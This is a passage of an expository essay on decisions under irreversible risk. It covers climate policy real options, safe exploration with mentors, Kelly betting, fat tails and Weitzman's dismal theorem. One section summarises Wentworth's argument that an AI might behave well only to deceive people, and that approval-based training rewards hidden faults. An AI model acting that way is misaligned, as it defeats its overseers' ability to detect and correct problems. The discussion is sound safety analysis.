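Limited evidence can also justify a partial commitment. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of eight components has a fault, and the controller can make 36 checks before the fault becomes dangerous. The controller narrowed the list to an average of 3.6 components and protected all of them. Its average reward per round was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for protecting all eight and 1 for knowing the faulty one from the start. Some agents can also get evidence without taking any risk themselves by asking someone who already knows the answer.

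### Delay can be irreversible too

The town assumed that it could still drain the marsh after the study. If there is more than a 50 percent chance that it will lose this option while it waits, it should drain the marsh at once. In general, an agent has to compare what it would permanently lose by acting with what it would permanently lose by waiting.

In climate policy, acting too late and spending too much can both cause large losses. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so delay causes lasting warming. But cutting emissions requires equipment and power plants that have few other uses, so a country that spends too much on them can't get its money back. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that preventive rules can also be hard to undo.

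Pindyck's 2001 paper illustrates the conflict with a policy that costs \$2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant per year. Each ton in the environment is expected to cause \$20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the pollutant decays annually. In ten years, society will learn whether the damage is \$10 or \$30 per ton, which are equally likely, and it can adopt the policy then if it hasn't already. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the policy prevents \$2.5 billion of expected damage, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends adopting it now.

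However, waiting is slightly better. It causes \$1.24 billion of extra damage but saves an expected \$1.33 billion in policy costs, because society spends the money later and may not have to spend it at all. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Policy costs saved by waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | \$1.33 billion | \$1.24 billion | Wait |
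| Pollutant decays by 1% a year | \$1.33 billion | \$1.49 billion | Act now |
| Damage turns out to be \$0 or \$40 | \$1.33 billion | \$0.82 billion | Wait |
| Society can reverse the policy and recover 90% of its cost | \$0.73 billion | \$0.82 billion | Act now |

More permanent pollution favors acting now, and so does a less permanent policy. In the third row, a risk of greater damage strengthens the case for waiting, because Pindyck kept the average damage at \$20 and so had to lower the low figure when he raised the high one. Society eventually adopts the policy if the damage turns out to be high, but if it turns out to be low, waiting saves the policy's whole cost.

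This conclusion would not hold if new evidence raised the high figure and left the low one unchanged, because that would also raise the average damage. The example also assumes that damage rises steadily with pollution. If ten more years of emissions could push the climate past a point of no return, adopting the policy later would no longer be enough in the bad case.

Early studies that compared the effects of unrecoverable spending on climate policy and long-lasting greenhouse gases tended to find that the spending mattered more. Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, found that unrecoverable spending lowers the best initial investment in cutting emissions and that long-lasting gases raise it, but by less. The risk of future damage also raised the best investment when it depended on the amount of gas in the atmosphere, though again by less than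 unrecoverable spending lowered it. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, also describes the effect of unrecoverable spending as often larger, and reexamines the question with a tipping point that society can still avoid.

Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, concludes that the net effect of the two irreversibilities is ambiguous. But he adds that early emission cuts also insure against a catastrophic outcome, a possibility that Martin Weitzman argued could dominate the calculation. *CO2 as a Risky Asset* (2024) similarly found that the risk of high long-term damage justifies stringent near-term cuts.

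Pindyck also questions whether waiting will bring the necessary evidence. The value of delay depends on that evidence arriving while society can still use it. Uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide warms the planet increased between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), although the wider range was an improvement if the earlier one was overconfident. The IPCC narrowed its range in 2021, but the economic damage from a given amount of warming is harder to estimate, and Pindyck thinks uncertainty about it may last for decades.

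Continuing as before also requires irreversible investments. A new coal-fired power station lasts for decades, and its owner can't turn it into a wind farm. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019) showed that a planner who expects tighter emissions limits should therefore stop building such plants earlier than if the investment were reversible. They calculated that limiting warming to 2°C would require ending investment in coal-fired power stations very soon.

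In more recent work, Campiglio et al. (2026) treat the need to cut emissions as settled and ask how quickly to do it. They weigh the cost of closing polluting plants early and moving capital to other uses against the damage from keeping the plants open.

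## Learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent

A learning agent often has to gather evidence by trying things. Standard learning theory shows that this can work very well. If an agent loses one point on each of 1,000 experiments and then acts perfectly for a million steps, its average regret is only about a thousandth of a point per step. But this calculation assumes that the agent survives its experiments. A driver who dies testing whether a bridge is safe can't make up the loss on later trips.

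Proofs that average regret shrinks toward zero therefore usually assume that the agent can recover from every error. Some assume that it can get from any state to any other, and others that somebody returns it to its starting point after each attempt.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Without an assumption of this kind, no learner can guarantee success. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward. The agent can't leave either state, and it doesn't know which action leads to which state.

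Suppose the left action leads to Heaven in one possible world and to Hell in another, and the right action does the opposite. An agent that goes left 70 percent of the time has a 30 percent chance of Hell in the first world and a 70 percent chance in the second. The two chances always add up to 100 percent, so at least one is 50 percent or more. In that world, the agent loses an average of at least about 500 points over 1,000 steps and 500,000 over a million. More computing power doesn't help, because the only evidence that distinguishes the worlds arrives after the agent has made a choice it can't undo.

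### Definitions that excuse the fatal error

Some definitions of success hide this problem because they measure an agent only against what it can still achieve. For example, an agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best value attainable from its current state. Every action in Hell gives zero reward, so an agent there counts as optimal whatever it does.

Some definitions of regret divide time into episodes and compare the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode, taking the damage from earlier episodes as given. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to do well by this measure in a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

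Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a similar result for agents that become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because any neglected course of action might lead to something better. The theorem is that if nothing the agent can do in its actual environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, every event eventually either happens or becomes something the agent can no longer bring about.

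An agent that keeps exploring will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer destroy itself. If each burst of exploration carries a 1 percent risk of destruction, the total risk is 63 percent after 100 bursts and 99.996 percent after 1,000. Exploring less often delays destruction but does not prevent it.

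### What the ways out assume

An agent can escape the Heaven or Hell problem only with some help from outside, and each kind of help has its own requirements.

| Way out | What it assumes | Example of where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | Somebody can undo the damage after each attempt | A car crash on a public road |
| A known safe policy | The agent starts with a policy that is safe under every plausible model | A situation nobody has handled before |
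| A mentor | Somebody who knows what is safe can step in when asked | An emergency that leaves no time to ask |
| Abstention | Doing nothing is safe | An aircraft already in flight |

A simulator is easy to reset, but it may omit the situations from which an agent can't recover. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) combines resets with a policy already known to be safe. The agent starts with this cautious policy, which it can learn from old data or in a simulator, and has a limit on the expected harm in each attempt. Before taking a new action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the cautious policy, and checks the total against the limit.

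Suppose the limit is 10 units of harm and the total so far is 4. The agent goes ahead if it estimates 5 units of further harm, but switches to the cautious policy if it estimates 7. It tries potentially unsafe behavior only inside its own model, where each run ends as soon as it would have to switch. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every real attempt stays within the limit, provided the cautious policy is as safe as they assume and the agent judges its own uncertainty correctly.

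### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent with no safe policy of its own. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable error. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff μ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product

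μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has a nearly perfect average but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The aim is therefore for total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality people learn whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

To learn from the mentor, the agent must be able to apply advice about one situation to similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their version of this assumption local generalization. Let x be the current situation and x′ an earlier one. Following the mentor's advice for x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most

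L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. For example, a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray and an otherwise identical 3.1-millimeter spot probably call for the same treatment. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimeters, a suitable measure of distance has to place the two spots far apart.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that local generalization alone isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. If the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, in some cases it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

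In one such case, a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has no information about at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is at best about 1 in 77,000.

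The agent can do much better if the mentor's choices follow a pattern. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. In each round, their agent takes three steps:

1. Use a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action.
2. Find the most similar past situation in which the mentor gave that answer.
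3. If it is similar enough, take the predicted action. Otherwise, ask.

The agent also occasionally asks questions at random to improve its predictions. Better predictions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one. If the check gets stricter as the period gets longer, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approach zero.

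This agent only tries to avoid catastrophes. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to agents that also seek reward in environments they can permanently change. In that paper, regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every step.

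The same algorithm still works. A permanent mistake can reduce the reward by at most one point in each of the T rounds, so the regret is at most about T times the bound for avoiding catastrophe. If that bound is 3 percent, the agent loses at most about 3 percent of the maximum possible reward.

But the number of questions the agent needs can grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 questions in a million rounds with one feature, and 530,000 with ten. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem. Under the theory, the agent also can't learn from near misses the way a person does after a bad but survivable case of food poisoning.

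### Delegation and pessimism

Kosoy had already proved a guarantee for a different kind of agent, which has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, in which it draws a hypothesis at random, acts on it for a while, and then draws another. However, it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates, letting the advisor act while it watches.

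In the Heaven or Hell problem, delegating once is enough. If the advisor goes left, the agent can rule out the world in which left leads to Hell.

Kosoy's bound on the share of value lost shrinks as h^(−1/4), where h is the effective horizon in steps, while the number of delegations grows roughly as h^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound falls to a tenth and the agent makes about ten times as many delegations. The bound measures loss relative to the best policy rather than the advisor's, so the agent can learn to outperform an advisor whose choices are safe but usually mediocre.

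*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that applies the maxmin rule to its most probable models. The agent adds models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β.

Suppose the agent has three models with probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent. A familiar road is worth 0.6 under all of them. A shortcut is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third. With β at 90 percent, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the shortcut. Raising β to 96 percent makes it consider the third model as well, so it takes the familiar road.

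Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. The agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, then uses them to estimate what the mentor could achieve. The more this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case, the more likely the agent is to let the mentor act. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it.

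They also prove that, for any event in a very broad class, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause that event. If a new event is harmless in one model, the agent's set of models can include another that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. No evidence from before the event can distinguish the two, so a pessimistic enough agent takes the bad one into account. The designers don't have to foresee or define the event. But the agent also leaves beneficial innovations to its mentor.

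| | When the agent asks | Benchmark | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | The situation is too unfamiliar | The mentor | Measuring similarity, and the number of questions |
| Kosoy | The advisor might never take the action | The best policy | Listing every hypothesis |
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do much better | The mentor | Computing beliefs and plans |

Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent both require realizability. If every hypothesis wrongly implies that the advisor might take a fatal action, Kosoy's agent may take that action without asking. The agent of Plaut and colleagues doesn't need a model of the world, but its class of policies must include the mentor's.

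In all three designs, the mentor chooses an action instead of approving the agent's plan. This is safer when plans are complicated because, as Cohen and Hutter note, a mentor may never take a dangerous sequence of actions by accident but still fail to recognize it when someone else begins it.

### Learning without a mentor

Human supervision may be too expensive when there are many agents. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore studies an agent that has no mentor. In each round, the agent can either abstain for a reward of zero or commit to an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 point but lose any amount.

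They assume that the policy earns a positive reward in one familiar situation and that its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. Suppose the policy earns 0.5 in the familiar situation and its reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance. Committing at a distance of 3 can then lose at most 2.5 points, but at a distance of 1,000 it could lose up to 999.5.

The agent commits only in a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops committing in any part of it where results have shown the policy to be harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead, because a longer future can absorb larger losses. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero. The agent still makes mistakes inside the region, so the method limits the size of losses but doesn't prevent every permanent one.

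Liaw and Plaut also prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution can't help if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent then has no safe way to find out whether it is avoiding a disaster or missing a benefit.

Abstaining doesn't show the agent what would have happened if it had acted, so its belief can be self-confirming, like that of the driver who never goes back to the reopened bridge. Abstaining also has to be safe at the time. For example, a surgeon can decline to begin an operation but can't safely walk away halfway through.

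### A prediction that hides the fall

An agent with plenty of data about a trap can still overlook it if its model averages the possible outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in planners that predict what a camera will see. Engineers usually train such models to minimize squared error, which makes the average outcome the best single prediction. If an agent walking over thin ice gets across half the time and falls through half the time, the model predicts something in between that matches neither outcome and doesn't show a fall.

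In their example, the direct route takes 10 steps across the ice, but the agent falls through half the time and is then stuck until the attempt ends at step 50. The expected time is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps.

The agent should take the detour around the ice, which takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10 + 40p steps on average, where p is the risk, so the detour is better whenever the risk is above 25 percent. If an attempt lasted 500 steps, the detour would be better at any risk above about 2 percent. A planner that uses only the average prediction crosses the ice in every case.

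The usual way of scoring plans makes this worse, because it measures how close the agent ends up to its goal. An agent stuck in the ice five steps from the goal scores better than one that is farther away but can still move. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the same model but sampled eight possible futures for each plan and scored them by the expected time to reach the goal. They learned these times from recorded attempts in which no agent got out of the ice, so the learned time from the ice to the goal became very long.

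The planner can also make later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way. Suppose two doors lead to the goal in 10 steps each, but one of them is locked, and trying the wrong one adds 8 steps. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is open adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. A planner that must fix its whole route in advance can't use what the switch shows, so checking it would only make the route 2 steps longer.

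The table shows success rates on nine simulated tasks. The last column is for a policy that chooses actions directly, without planning.

| Task | Standard planner | New planner | Direct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin ice | 75.0% | 99.5% | 67.0% |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Random pushes, nothing permanent | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Locked door | 0.0% | 71.0% | 0.0% |
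| Arm that can break, thin danger zone | 60.5% | 92.0% | 78.0% |
| Arm that can break, larger danger zone | 57.0% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| Pushing a block past a pit | 37.5% | 13.5% | 31.0% |
| Pushing a block, pusher can fall | 46.0% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Carrying a cube past a hole | 0.0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |
| Average | 45.4% | 66.8% | 56.9% |

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the changes separately on the ice, the cracked floor and the two arm tasks. Without any of the changes, the planner succeeded 55 percent of the time. Sampling several futures but still scoring them by distance raised this to 62 percent, and scoring a single prediction by time raised it to 68 percent. Sampling several futures and scoring them by time raised it to 89 percent. The planner therefore had to both predict the fall and treat it as permanent. Giving the single-prediction planner about 20 times as many candidate plans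 helped only on the ice.

The new planner did poorly on the last three tasks for other reasons. The safe route around the pit starts by moving away from the goal, and the planner didn't look far enough ahead to account for the benefit. In the cube task, the model barely represented the cube's position. The method also depends on records of agents that have already fallen, which are easy to collect in a simulator but may be unacceptable to collect elsewhere.

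### Does trial and error give enough warning?

Engineers also learn from recorded failures. They try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that if this process works for making AI safe, humanity will probably survive, so research should concentrate on cases where it fails. Two well-known possibilities are that an AI's abilities grow so suddenly that the design has to be right the first time, and that an AI behaves well only to deceive people. Wentworth concentrates on more ordinary failures.

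People may hide problems. If an executive pays programmers to reduce error messages, the programmers can make the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human approval has a similar effect, because it rewards faults that people overlook. People may also not know what to ask. Somebody who gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator might never ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Finally, harm can take too long to show up in ordinary tests. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the damage.

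Critics reply that smaller failures usually give warning. Trial and error can work to varying degrees, depending on how quick and clear the feedback is. Even if one crucial attempt must succeed the first time, engineers can learn beforehand from weaker systems and from small tests designed to fail safely. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully extend this to all situations. But its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

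Wentworth concedes that organizations have always hidden problems without destroying humanity. He says this is because humanity was hard to destroy with twentieth-century technology, and that the public often learned of a problem only after a disaster. Those disasters served as warnings because people survived them.

Both sides could be right about different systems. Suppose a system produces 99 near misses for every catastrophe. The chance that a catastrophe comes before any visible near miss is then 1 percent. If incentives hide 95 percent of the near misses, that chance rises to 17 percent. If people train away every visible symptom, the catastrophe is the first sign of trouble. Near misses also serve as warnings only if they have the same cause as the catastrophe. For example, a bridge that creaks under heavy trucks gives warning of an overload, but not of a flood.

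## Compounding losses, rare extremes and the chance that the model itself is flawed

If each loss leaves an agent with less to rebuild from, a small error repeated many times can cost it almost all its wealth, even if no single mistake is fatal.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time. Every dollar she bets on heads earns 10 cents on average, so to maximize her average wealth she should bet everything on every toss. After ten tosses, her average wealth would be 2.6 times what she started with, but she would have a 99.7 percent chance of being broke. The whole average comes from the one run in about 395 in which all ten tosses land heads.

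John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that gamblers maximize their long-run rate of growth instead. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Let p be the chance of winning. Over many bets, the share of wins approaches p, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per bet by

G(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

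Growth is highest where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. With p at 55 percent, the gambler should stake 10 percent of her wealth each time, and it will grow by 0.5 percent per bet. The table shows what happens if she follows this rule with the wrong estimate of p.

| Believed chance of heads | Stake | Growth per bet | Median result of 1,000 bets, starting with \$100 | Chance of ending ahead |
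|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | \$100 | 0% |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.38% | \$4,260 | 99% |
| 55% (correct) | 10% | 0.50% | \$14,970 | 94% |
| 57.5% | 15% | 0.37% | \$4,190 | 79% |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | \$87 | 49% |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% | Less than a cent | 5% |

Every bet in the table has a positive expected profit. At a stake of 30 percent, her expected wealth grows by 3 percent per bet, but almost all of that growth comes from a few very lucky runs.

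For small errors, betting too much reduces growth about as much as betting too little. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) uses the approximation that growth is roughly 2fδ − f²/2, where 0.5 + δ is the chance of winning and f is the fraction staked. Growth, like the fishery's catch, falls to zero at twice the best rate. If the best stake is 10 percent, stakes of 5 and 15 percent produce almost the same growth, but the larger stake is far more likely to leave the gambler with a loss. Large errors are also much worse when they lead to betting too much. A gambler who bets nothing keeps her \$100, while one who is certain of heads stakes everything and loses it the first time the coin lands tails.

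A wrong belief lowers the long-run growth rate of a gambler's wealth by exactly the relative entropy from the truth to the belief. A gambler who believes the chance of heads is b stakes a fraction 2b − 1 of her wealth, so a win multiplies her wealth by 2b and a loss by 2(1 − b). Her wealth is therefore proportional to the probability that her belief gave to the results so far. If she believes 60 percent and the true chance is 55 percent, it typically takes about 580 tosses before the results are 20 times as probable under the true odds as under her belief. At that point, a rival who started with the same money and bet the same way using the true odds has exactly 20 times as much as she does.

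### Why practitioners bet less

Real gamblers and investors have to estimate their chances. Suppose the gambler's estimate is equally likely to be 50 or 60 percent when the truth is 55. The estimate is right on average, but it leads her to stake either nothing or 20 percent of her wealth, and neither stake makes it grow. If she halves every stake, she bets either nothing or the ideal 10 percent, and growth averages 0.25 percent per bet.

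Betting a fixed share of what the Kelly formula recommends is called fractional Kelly. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes a result showing that this is equivalent to using the full formula with shrunken estimates, the same correction that removes the optimizer's curse. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, compared several methods and got the highest returns from one that allowed for errors in the probabilities and wagered much less than the standard formula.

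In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment that the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai considered. It had an 80 percent chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19 percent chance of breaking even and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The Kelly formula gives a stake of 97.5 percent of one's wealth, but Pabrai invested 10 percent. Ziemba and MacLean think a stake far below the formula's was appropriate, partly because he could have miscalculated the probabilities.

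Even a gambler with perfect estimates may find the full Kelly stake too risky. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 percent of the amount staked. Gamblers started with \$1,000. With full Kelly stakes, the median run ended with \$17,269, but about 8 percent of runs ended with \$500 or less, and the worst ended with \$18. With half those stakes, the median was \$8,043, 1 percent of runs ended with \$500 or less, and the worst ended with \$145.

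The economist Paul Samuelson's more basic objection was that maximizing growth isn't the same as maximizing utility. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 paper, concedes that over enough bets a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who bets according to his own taste for risk. But being richer almost every time may not be worth the rare bad runs. Kelly's rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth W. Someone whose utility is −1/W should stake only 5 percent on the coin, however many tosses remain. Ziemba accepts Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct but still finds the rule valuable for long series of favorable bets.

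### Fat tails

The right stake can depend on a loss that has never occurred. Suppose each bet on the coin also carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 times the stake. Any stake of 5 percent or more could then wipe the gambler out, so the Kelly rule recommends just under 5 percent instead of 10. A record of 1,000 tosses would almost certainly contain no such loss, and a gambler who relied on it would bet about twice as much. Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017) show in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* that the rule can recommend not betting at all when possible losses have no limit. They see this as a fault, since a bettor who used only a sample of results would often stake much more.

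A distribution has a fat tail if the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink more slowly than exponentially. Suppose a river rises more than 2 meters above normal once in 44 years. The table compares how often larger floods happen under a normal distribution, which has thin tails, and under a power law in which doubling the height makes a flood four times rarer.

| | Over 2 meters | Over 4 meters | Over 8 meters |
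|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Every 44 years | Every 32,000 years | Every 1.6 quadrillion years |
| Power law | Every 44 years | Every 176 years | Every 703 years |

A town with 50 years of records can hardly tell whether its floods follow the normal distribution or the power law. The chance of seeing no flood above 4 meters in that time is 99.8 percent under the normal distribution and 75 percent under the power law, so the absence of such floods favors the normal distribution by only 4 to 3.

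The expected damage could still differ enormously. If damage is proportional to the square of the height, a flood of 4 to 8 meters does on average four times as much damage as one of 2 to 4 meters, but under the power law such floods are a quarter as common. Each further doubling of height therefore adds the same amount to the expected damage. The total is infinite unless something limits the size of floods or the damage they can do.

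### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change presents this problem on a global scale. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he combined 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He estimated about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and about a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. When he included gases that the warming itself could release, for example from thawing permafrost, these temperatures rose to about 10°C and 20°C with the same probabilities. Weitzman called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but his main result, the dismal theorem, doesn't depend on them.

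The theorem sets consumption today to 1 and compares it with C, consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage. Let Y be the logarithm of C. Weitzman used a standard utility function in which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), or exp(−ηY), where η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption has halved. The average of exp(−ηY), discounted for time, is the amount of consumption society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future.

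Suppose first that Y has a normal distribution with mean zero and known standard deviation s. Without the discount, the average is exp(η²s²/2). With η = 2, it is 1.6 for s = 0.5, 7.4 for s = 1, about 3,000 for s = 2 and 66 million for s = 3.

If society doesn't know s, it has to learn it from n observations. Weitzman started from prior beliefs that give larger values of s less weight, in proportion to s^(−k), where k can be any number. After n observations, the weight on very large values falls off as s^(−(n + k)). More data make it fall faster, but always as a power of s, while the value of a guaranteed unit grows as exp(2s²). For any finite n, this growth eventually outpaces the decline in weight, so the unit's average value over all s is infinite. Expected utility is infinitely negative for the same reason.

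Each of the normal distributions has thin tails, but mixing them produces a fat-tailed Student-t distribution, because the agent can't rule out that the true spread is much larger than it appears from the data. Weitzman showed that the same happens for almost any distribution with an unknown scale, even one with a limited range of outcomes once the scale is known.

Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, D, below which civilization doesn't survive. He linked D to how much consumption society would trade for a lower risk of extinction. With η = 2, D is about 1 percent of current consumption if society values survival at 100 times current consumption, and about 0.1 percent if it values survival at 1,000 times. By the theorem, as the value of survival rises without limit, so does the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, however much data society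 has.

The value of a guaranteed unit of consumption depends heavily on D. An extra unit at the minimum is worth 1/D², which is 10,000 if D is 1 percent and a million if D is 0.1 percent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of falling to the minimum therefore adds 10 to the value of a guaranteed unit in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

### Does the theorem justify unlimited spending?

Nordhaus (2010) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. In particular, an extra unit of consumption must become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. An agent with such preferences would give up almost everything to eliminate any chance of zero consumption, however small, and people don't behave that way. The infinity can also come from absurdly low levels of consumption. If n + k is 100 and η is 2, the fat tail starts to dominate only when consumption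 falls to roughly 10^(−22) of today's level, far less than one cent for the entire world.

Pindyck argued in 2011 that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a fat tail alone doesn't justify a drastic policy, and thin-tailed beliefs may justify a stricter one. Suppose consumption can't fall below 10 percent of today's level, and an extra unit is worth 1 today, 4 if consumption halves and 100 at the minimum. Fat-tailed beliefs that give a 1 percent chance of halving and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the minimum contribute 0.05 to the expected value of a guaranteed unit. Thin-tailed beliefs that give a 10 percent chance of halving and no chance of worse contribute 0.4. Pindyck also notes that society faces other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics, and can't spend nearly everything on each.

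John Horowitz and Andreas Lange objected that an infinite value for the first guaranteed unit doesn't mean that society should keep saving more. Once society has set aside a reserve x, consumption can't fall below x, and with η = 2 a further unit is worth at most 1/x². If future generations have a 1 percent chance of having nothing without the reserve, and will be rich if that doesn't happen, society should save about 9 percent of its current consumption. If the chance is one in a million, it should save about 0.1 percent. But this assumes a reserve that would survive the catastrophe, and cutting emissions doesn't guarantee one.

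Weitzman had anticipated the reply that one could put a limit on losses. He agreed that this removes the infinity, but said that the answer then depends on a limit nobody understands, just as it depends on D. He thought the problem could be avoided only if there is good reason to believe that total losses are limited, as when a risk affects only a small part of someone's wealth. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics.

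In 2021, the IPCC narrowed its estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide to a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. This makes extreme warming look less likely, although it does not rule out higher values. But Weitzman had argued that even if warming had a firm upper limit, the possible loss of welfare would still be almost unlimited in practice, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do.

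The critics seem right that the theorem gives no reason to spend without limit. But it does show that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on assumptions about the worst cases, where there are almost no data, and leaving those cases out is also an assumption about them.

### When the risk calculation is wrong

Weitzman's society is unsure of a number in its model, but a risk estimate can also rest on a faulty theory or an arithmetical mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on the probability of a catastrophe really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

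P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

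Lowering the report's figure further would hardly change the total risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist said in a talk that the chance of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) producing a disastrous black hole was below 10^(−40). A reader with the same doubts about the argument would still put the risk at one in a million. These doubts make almost no difference if a report puts the risk at 10 percent.

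### Castle Bravo

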